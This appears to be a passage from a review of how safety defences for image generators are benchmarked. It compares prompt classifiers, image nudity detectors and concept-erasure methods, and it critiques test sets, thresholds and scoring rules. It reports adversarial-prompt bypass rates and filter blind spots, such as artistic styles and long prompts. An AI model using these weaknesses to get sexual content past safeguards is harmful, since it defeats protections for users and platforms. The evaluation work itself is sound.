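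This makes I2P more useful for testing defences by the images generated than for testing prompt detectors. If a detector passes an I2P prompt that looks harmless, the test counts this as a miss, even though a careful human reader might have passed it too. HyPE's recall of 66% on I2P\* could therefore be an underestimate.

### Moderation tools on the relabelled prompts

Jin and colleagues also relabelled prompts from other sources and kept 3,750 that the annotators confirmed as unsafe, including 521 sexual ones. They added 2,000 adversarial prompts and 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts by real users. The harmless prompts are better controls than photo captions, which a detector may recognise by their style alone.

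| Tool | Sexual prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 30.5% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 86.9% | 14.6% |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | 75.6% | 2.2% |
| Azure Text Moderation | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Google Text Moderation | 71.4% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI Omni-Moderation | 69.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.2% | 28.7% |

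GPT-4o caught the most sexual prompts but blocked more than half of the harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 prompts were sexual, GPT-4o would refuse about 93 of them, along with about 5,400 harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool would refuse 70 sexual prompts and 14 harmless ones. Adding example prompts to GPT-4o's instructions nearly halved its false alarms, so its results depend heavily on them. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current language models.

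DistilBERT Text Checker appears to be a version of DiffGuard, since it comes from the Hugging Face account of one of DiffGuard's developers. It blocked 2.2% of harmless prompts here, which is another reason to doubt the rates of 97% and more in Maljkovic and colleagues' comparison. The result for Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, is also suspicious. It supposedly caught no unsafe prompts yet classified 68.1% of all prompts correctly, but a detector that passed every prompt would have classified only 63.5% correctly.

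Jin and colleagues filtered the DiffusionDB prompts before the test. That may have removed the hardest harmless cases, such as prompts about nude lipstick, so the false positive rates could be higher in practice.

### T2I-RiskyPrompt and its filters

Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt so that its prompts would reliably produce images that match their labels. It has 6,432 prompts in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. These divide into 14 subcategories, including explicit pornography and borderline pornography. A prompt can have both of these labels, because some generators produce a milder picture from an explicit prompt.

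Zhang and colleagues began with 12,251 prompts. They had language models rewrite each one to make its risky content clear, and instructed the models to stay within 70 tokens. After removing near-duplicates, they generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded prompts whose images lacked the intended content. On average across eight generators, 74% of images from the final prompts were risky, compared with 32% for I2P.

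They then put several filters around Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the risk ratio, based on two images per prompt.

| Filter | Explicit | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 92.3% |
| Keyword list | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| NSFW-T, a prompt classifier | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| NSFW-I, an image classifier | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| Q16, an image classifier | 83.4% | 83.7% |
| All four together | 0% | 0% |

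The keyword list looks excellent because it was built from the benchmark's own prompts. GPT-4o extracted keywords from them, and the researchers used the 20 most frequent for pornography. A list made without access to those prompts would probably do much worse, as the word list in Jin and colleagues' test did.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk is generally easier to identify in prompts than in images. Their benchmark favours that result because rewriting the prompts made the risk explicit in the text and would have removed much of the indirect wording that makes text filtering difficult. The benchmark also has no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. NSFW-T is the same filter as the NSFW-Classifier, which blocked 35% to 39% of COCO captions in other tests, and the risk ratio does not measure this overblocking.

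How safe a generator seems also depends on whether the prompts are explicit or borderline. Without a defense, PixArt-alpha had a risk ratio of 20.8% on explicit prompts, compared with 70.7% for SDXL. On borderline prompts the two were close, at 59.5% and 66.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PixArt-alpha's developers trained it to suppress explicit content, and such training may not extend to milder requests.

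### How the choice of prompts changes the verdict

A filter's score can depend heavily on the test prompts, so a single result can mislead. NSFW-Classifier caught 65% of the unsafe prompts in I2P\* but 95% of those in NSFW56K. On T2I-RiskyPrompt's explicit prompts, it removed 99% of the risk.

In Zhao and colleagues' test, SAFREE similarly removed 81% of the harmful content that NudeNet found on I2P, but on T2I-RiskyPrompt it lowered the risk ratio for pornography only from 97.6% to 87.9%. Part of the gap comes from T2I-RiskyPrompt's scoring rule, which counts a prompt against the defence if either of its two images is risky. If the two images were independent, those ratios would mean that about 85% and 65% of individual images were risky, which is still a weak result. SAFREE also had to suppress several kinds of content at once on T2I-RiskyPrompt.

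Yang and colleagues compared their own method, UVR, with five other defences on FLUX.1-dev. They ran them all on both the 854 I2P prompts and a harder set of 1,039 adversarial prompts, which makes for a cleaner comparison. UVR acts inside the image model, where it finds and disrupts patches of the unfinished picture that resemble stored examples of nudity. Of the six defences, only DES acts on the text encoder, and the test included no prompt detector.

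| Defence | Unsafe images, I2P | Unsafe images, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| EraseAnything | 10.1% | 25.5% |
| DES | 9.5% | 23.3% |
| UCE | 6.2% | 23.0% |
| ESD | 5.6% | 18.6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 5.4% | 21.2% |
| UVR | 4.7% | 9.3% |

EraseAnything, a form of concept erasure, had the highest rate of the five on both sets, at 10.07% on I2P (86 of 854) and 25.5% on the harder set (265 of 1,039). That increase overstates how much the defence weakened, because the undefended rate rose too. EraseAnything removed 58% of the unsafe images on I2P and 41% on the harder set. Safe Latent Diffusion was slightly ahead of ESD on I2P but behind it on the harder set. UVR's lead over the next-best defence was less than one percentage point on I2P and more than nine on the harder set, so a test on I2P alone would have made the methods look almost equal.

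The 91% "erase rate" in the paper's abstract also needs careful reading, because Yang and colleagues define it as the share of images that are not unsafe, including those that would have been harmless anyway. By that definition, FLUX.1-dev with no defence has an erase rate of 76% on I2P and 57% on the harder set.

### What a nudity detector counts

NudeNet labels individual body parts, and researchers choose which ones make an image unsafe. Yang and colleagues count buttocks, breasts and genitals, while Huang and colleagues, in their test of AEGIS, also count feet and armpits. An image of a clothed but barefoot figure would therefore be unsafe only under Huang and colleagues' rule. This may help explain why the two teams got such different results for DES on FLUX.1. On I2P prompts, DES lowered the unsafe rate from 24.2% to 9.5% in Yang and colleagues' test, but only from 37% to 34% in Huang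 and colleagues'. The teams also used different selections of prompts, which may also account for some of the difference.

Counting exposed body parts instead of unsafe images can also change a ranking. On I2P, DES left fewer unsafe images than EraseAnything (81 against 86) but more exposed body parts (115 against 88). Which defence did better depends on whether an image with two exposed parts should count as worse than an image with one.

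Each detection also has a confidence score, and the researcher sets the threshold above which detections count. Suppose that, out of 100 images, defence A leaves 5 clear nudes and 30 doubtful detections, while defence B leaves 15 clear nudes and 5 doubtful detections. With a high threshold, the nudity rates are 5% for A and 15% for B. With a threshold of zero, which Qiu and colleagues used for the embedding sanitiser, the rates are 35% for A and 20% for B, so B looks better. Partly covered or distorted bodies could easily produce doubtful detections, so the threshold may especially affect the measured nudity rate of a defence that works imperfectly.

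Image style is another problem. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images, some from the web and some from Lexica. The next table gives the classifiers' F1 scores for sexual images.

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Stable Diffusion's image checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
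| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Qu and colleagues found that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Stable Diffusion's checker often missed nudity in an artistic style and in grids of small pictures. MultiHeaded probably did better because it was trained on AI-generated images, while NudeNet and NSFW_Detector were trained on real ones. NudeNet's scores may also be low partly because an image can be sexual without showing any of the body parts it detects.

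A detector's errors distort the nudity rate in a predictable way. If a share $p$ of images contain nudity, and the detector has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the measured rate is

$$m = rp + f(1-p)$$

If, for illustration, $p = 60\%$, $r = 60\%$ and $f = 5\%$, the measured rate is 38%. Suppose a defence leaves all the nudity in place but makes the pictures look more like paintings, so that recall $r$ falls to 40%. The measured rate drops to 26%, and the defence appears to have removed almost a third of the nudity. This is a concern for VALOR, which asks for an illustration style when its image checker rejects a picture. It also matters for tests on Ring-A-Bell, whose prompts request explicit artwork.

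### Refusals, blank pictures and harmless pictures

A prompt detector may refuse a request, an image checker may return a black rectangle, and an embedding-level defence may return a picture of a clothed person. NudeNet would find no nudity in any of these cases, and the risk ratio in T2I-RiskyPrompt does not distinguish between them either, though only the last gives the user a usable picture.

The way researchers count refusals can hide a filter's damage to harmless requests. Suppose a filter refuses 40 out of 100 harmless prompts and leaves the other 60 unchanged. If researchers calculate the CLIP score only from the returned pictures, it will hardly change, despite the 40 refusals. If they count the refusals as blank pictures, the score will fall sharply. A fair report would give the refusal rate and the quality of the returned pictures separately.

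Researchers can also overstate a defence's failures by assuming that every prompt that gets past it produces a harmful image. Jin and colleagues measured bypasses and harmful images separately in a pipeline with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt detector and MultiHeaded as the image checker. With one type of adversarial prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of attempts passed both checks, but only 8.25% produced a harmful image. Counting every bypass as a successful attack would therefore make the attack success rate about seven times as high as counting only harmful images.

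### What most studies leave out

Few of the studies give token counts, and those that limit prompt length tend to allow only short prompts. T2I-RiskyPrompt caps its prompts at 70 tokens, which is within CLIP's token limit, so they cannot test what happens when a prompt exceeds that limit. Jin and colleagues compare tools by type of content rather than by prompt length.

The test sets contain almost no long harmless prompts. The usual controls are short COCO captions, and even the more realistic DiffusionDB prompts don't show whether false alarms become more common as harmless prompts get longer. The paired design described earlier would fill this gap.

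Human review of the pictures is also rare. In the example above from Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o judged the images from 8.25% of attempts harmful, and people confirmed nearly all of these (8.0% of attempts). However, the human figure is never higher than GPT-4o's in their results, which suggests that people checked only the images GPT-4o had flagged. If so, the review could correct false alarms but not find nudity that GPT-4o had missed. People also disagree with each other. UnsafeBench's annotators agreed on 78% of the images.

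Researchers still test many defences only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Zhang and colleagues tested eight generators without a defence, but tested all their defences and filters only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. That generator has the same token limit as a CLIP-based detector, so the test cannot show what the detector would miss if it screened prompts for a generator that accepts longer ones, such as FLUX.2.
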